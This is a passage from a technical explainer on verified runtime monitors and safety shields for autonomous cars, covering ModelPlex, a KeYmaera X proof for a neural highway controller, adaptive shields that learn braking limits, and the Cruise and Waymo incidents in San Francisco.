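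Let x be a value before the controller runs and x⁺ the same value afterwards. ModelPlex starts with the formula

⟨controller⟩ (every variable x equals x⁺)

which is true if some run of the proved controller could have produced the values that the real controller has just produced. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) describes how the method reduces the problem to one pass through the control loop. The prover then simplifies the formula until only arithmetic is left. For the braking controller, the result is

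x⁺ = x ∧ v⁺ = v ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ (u⁺ = −b ∨ (u⁺ = a ∧ m − x ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)))

The controller may not change the position or speed directly, and it must reset the clock. It may always brake, but may accelerate only if the gap is large enough. An onboard computer can check these conditions almost instantly because the difficult reasoning took place before the drive.

A second monitor applies the same idea to the car's motion. If the model assumes braking at 6 m/s², the car's speed must fall by 0.6 m/s in each 0.1-second cycle. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², it falls by 0.3 m/s. No run of the model produces that smaller drop, so the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies.

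That report can come too late. In the earlier wet-road example, the monitor detects the problem one cycle after the car starts to brake. By then the car needs 66 metres to stop but has only 32, so it hits the obstacle at 51 km/h.

Sensor errors delay detection further. If each speed reading can be off by up to 0.2 m/s, the measured drop in speed over one cycle can be off by up to 0.4 m/s, so a wet road can look like a dry one. The monitor needs three cycles to distinguish the two with certainty.

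### A neural network that had not learned to brake

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, guarded a neural network that drives a simulated car in a single highway lane. In each cycle, the network chooses to brake, hold its speed or accelerate. The researchers proved that the guarded car never hits the car ahead or behind, however long the trip. The proof holds even if the other car accelerates or brakes at any moment within its limits, and the guarded car's braking and reaction time vary within known limits.

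The fallback is to brake if the other car is ahead and to accelerate if it is behind. The experiments cover only the first case. Braking then always passes the check, while holding speed v behind a car with speed w requires

gap > vT + v²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

where b is the weakest braking of the guarded car and B the hardest braking of the car ahead. For accelerating, the condition is algebraically the same as the following distance in RSS.

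KeYmaera X completed the eight proofs in three minutes of computing time. The proof scripts range from 8 to 326 commands. The longest simplifies the monitor's formula. The shortest transfers the safety theorem to a controller with the network's three outputs, using a refinement the researchers had already proved. None of the proofs depends on the network's weights.

Engineers can also use the monitor's condition to test a network before anyone drives with it. A verifier searches for states that satisfy the invariant but where the network chooses an action the monitor would reject. In 3.6 hours, it found 14,917 regions of such states. This count does not show how often the network errs, because the regions differ in size and a car may rarely enter them. Simulated drives from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593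 crashes when the car ahead made an emergency stop.

They then ran 1,000 simulations in which the car ahead braked hard and the network's car had only its weakest braking. Every run began while the car could still avoid a crash. It crashed in 996 runs without a monitor and in none with one. Its average driving score rose from 5.4 to 16.5 with the monitor.

The network's training data contained few emergency stops because the simulated drivers rarely made them. Prebet and colleagues trained a second network on traffic that often braked hard, and it completed 1,000 test runs without crashing, with no monitor running. The verifier still found 11,059 regions in which this second network chose a forbidden action, and simulations started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes in which the car ahead was braking. By the 3/r rule, 1,000 runs without a crash rule out only crash rates above 0.3%,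 and only for starting positions like those in the test.

The simulator did not move cars exactly as the model does, so the absence of crashes with the monitor is also a test result and does not follow from the theorem. A full check of the model would have failed in most states, so for one version of the guard the researchers checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. Some simulated cars crashed even while braking fully, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these crashes, which disappeared with finer steps.

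A more serious mismatch affected the networks supplied with the case study. Their "brake" command lowered the target speed by 5 m/s, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would accelerate to 15 m/s when told to brake. If engineers had connected the proved fallback to that command, the car could have accelerated into the vehicle ahead. The researchers trained their own networks with a brake command that slows the car.

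### Shields that learn how well the brakes work

A monitor's fixed limits must cover the worst case, so to allow for braking as weak as 3 m/s², the example car must keep a gap of 70 metres even on a dry road. Yao Feng, Jun Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, describe monitors that start with cautious limits and relax them as measurements come in. They call the combination of monitor, fallback and learning an adaptive shield.

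One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a given point, with the same braking formulas as the car. The train's actual acceleration depends on the commanded acceleration u:

actual acceleration = θu + φ

Here θ and φ are unknown constants, and weak brakes, for example, would lower θ. The shield keeps a lower limit on θ and an upper limit on φ, which together give a braking rate the train is guaranteed to achieve. These limits are symbols in the proof, so one proof covers every train of this form and every stage of the learning. The engineers must also prove that learning more never reclassifies a safe state as unsafe.

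Each measurement contains random noise, and averaging reduces it. If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent measurements exceeds the true value by more than

zσ/√n

with probability ε, where z depends on ε. For a probability of one in a million, z is about 4.75. Suppose σ is 0.5 m/s² and the measurements of a car's full braking average 5.5 m/s². The car can then rely on these figures:

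| Measurements | Braking the car can rely on | Gap needed to accelerate at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m/s² | 70 m |
| 1 | 3.1 m/s² | 67 m |
| 25 | 5.0 m/s² | 43 m |
| 100 | 5.3 m/s² | 41 m |

Every such update has a small chance of producing a wrong limit, so the shield has a safety budget, the total probability of failure that the engineers accept. Each update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the limits stop improving but remain in use.

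The program must select which measurements to average without access to their values. Otherwise it could keep only the measurements that make the brakes look strong. For a similar reason, the shield never reuses a measurement in a later cycle.

Feng and colleagues prove that a system with budget ε that starts in a safe state stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The theorem requires the equations of motion, the initial limits and the description of the noise to be correct. If an accelerometer always reads 1 m/s² too high, averaging does not remove the error, and after 100 measurements the shield would let the car accelerate at a gap of 35 metres when the car needs 39.

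The researchers tested their shields in simulations of trains, a robot looking for a bridge at night and an aircraft avoiding another. They compared an agent without a shield, one with an adaptive shield and one whose shield could not learn:

| Simulation | Score: no shield | Score: adaptive shield | Score: fixed shield | Average crashes in training without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
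| Train on varied tracks, low noise | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, high noise | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

No shielded agent crashed during or after training. Learning recovered much of the performance lost with a fixed shield, and shielding increased computing time during training by at most 15%. The robot with a fixed shield never learned to cross the river, while the one with an adaptive shield learned to approach it, switch on its lamp and search for the bridge. But the simulators satisfied the theorem's conditions by design, so the absence of crashes is not evidence that real brakes and sensors would satisfy them.

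The failure budget also adds up across a fleet. In four of the five settings, it was one in ten million per simulated trip. If 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's fleet, each made 20 such trips a day, the theorem would allow about three failures a year.

Road grip is harder to learn than a constant because it changes along the road. For trains on unknown slopes, the researchers assume that the slope's effect changes by no more than a known amount per metre, and the shield restricts the train more as it moves away from its last measurement. If a car's braking could fall by 0.05 m/s² per metre, a limit of 5.5 m/s² would shrink to 4.5 m/s² after 20 metres. Black ice can begin within a metre, and if the assumption allows for such a sudden change, the car is left with its original worst-case limit.

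### The Cruise car that pulled over with a person underneath

Runtime monitors, like the proofs, depend on correct perception. The choice of fallback manoeuvre can depend on it too, and in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 a perception error led to the wrong choice.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, reconstructed the events in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator:

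| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.8 | It stops, then almost immediately moves off to pull over |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
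| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The first impact may have been unavoidable. A proof of the braking controller would not have covered it, because such proofs exclude obstacles that appear within the braking distance. The dragging resulted from the choice of fallback. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

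Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that tracked nearby objects detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error kept the software from detecting this. Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed, so the software apparently worked as designed but with wrong information.

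The fallback therefore depended on the map and on the same object tracking that had just failed, while staying still would have required neither. A fallback should rely on fewer assumptions than the driving it replaces. Pulling over relies on more assumptions than stopping, namely that the path is clear and nobody is under the car.

One monitor stopped the car four seconds after it had moved off, when the left rear wheel turned differently from the others and the software treated this as a malfunction. The check was meant to find faults in the vehicle rather than people beneath it. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

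Engineers could have found the dangerous response with a model that included both a collision detector that may report the wrong side, an error like the false prediction in the school-bus case, and a state in which a person is under the car. In the simple braking proof, a car that has stopped before the obstacle is safe, and the model does not represent a person the car has already hit.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed the collision detection so that a car would stay where it was in this situation. It kept the pull-over manoeuvre for other collisions, since a car that stops in traffic after a minor scrape creates a different danger. A stricter rule would allow the manoeuvre only when the car has positive evidence that nobody is under it or touching it.

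### Cars that stopped in junctions during a power cut

Stopping can also be the wrong fallback. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights on major roads. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights flashing, some in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

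Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they continue, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). On the day of the power cut, they got through more than 7,000 dark junctions. IoT Insider reported that the number of failed lights caused a surge in requests to the human support teams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights.

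Asking for help works only if an answer arrives in time. Suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute and 150 arrive. The queue grows by 50 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes for an answer. In the Austin school bus case the remote answer was wrong, whereas here the likely problem was delay. A proof about one car could include a time limit for the answer, but whether support staff can meet it depends on how many other cars are asking for help.

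Each stopped car could satisfy a specification that forbids driving into anything. The harm came from many cars stopping at once, which a monitor in a single car cannot prevent. California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that Koopman asked what would happen in an earthquake, with "thousands of robotaxis blocking the road".

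Waymo announced a software update to handle power cuts better. Engineers could prove, for each car, a requirement that it never enters a junction unless it can leave without waiting for a remote answer. The car would then wait at the stop line instead of in the middle of the junction. It could still block its lane, so Waymo would also need to limit how many cars it sends into an area where the traffic lights have failed.
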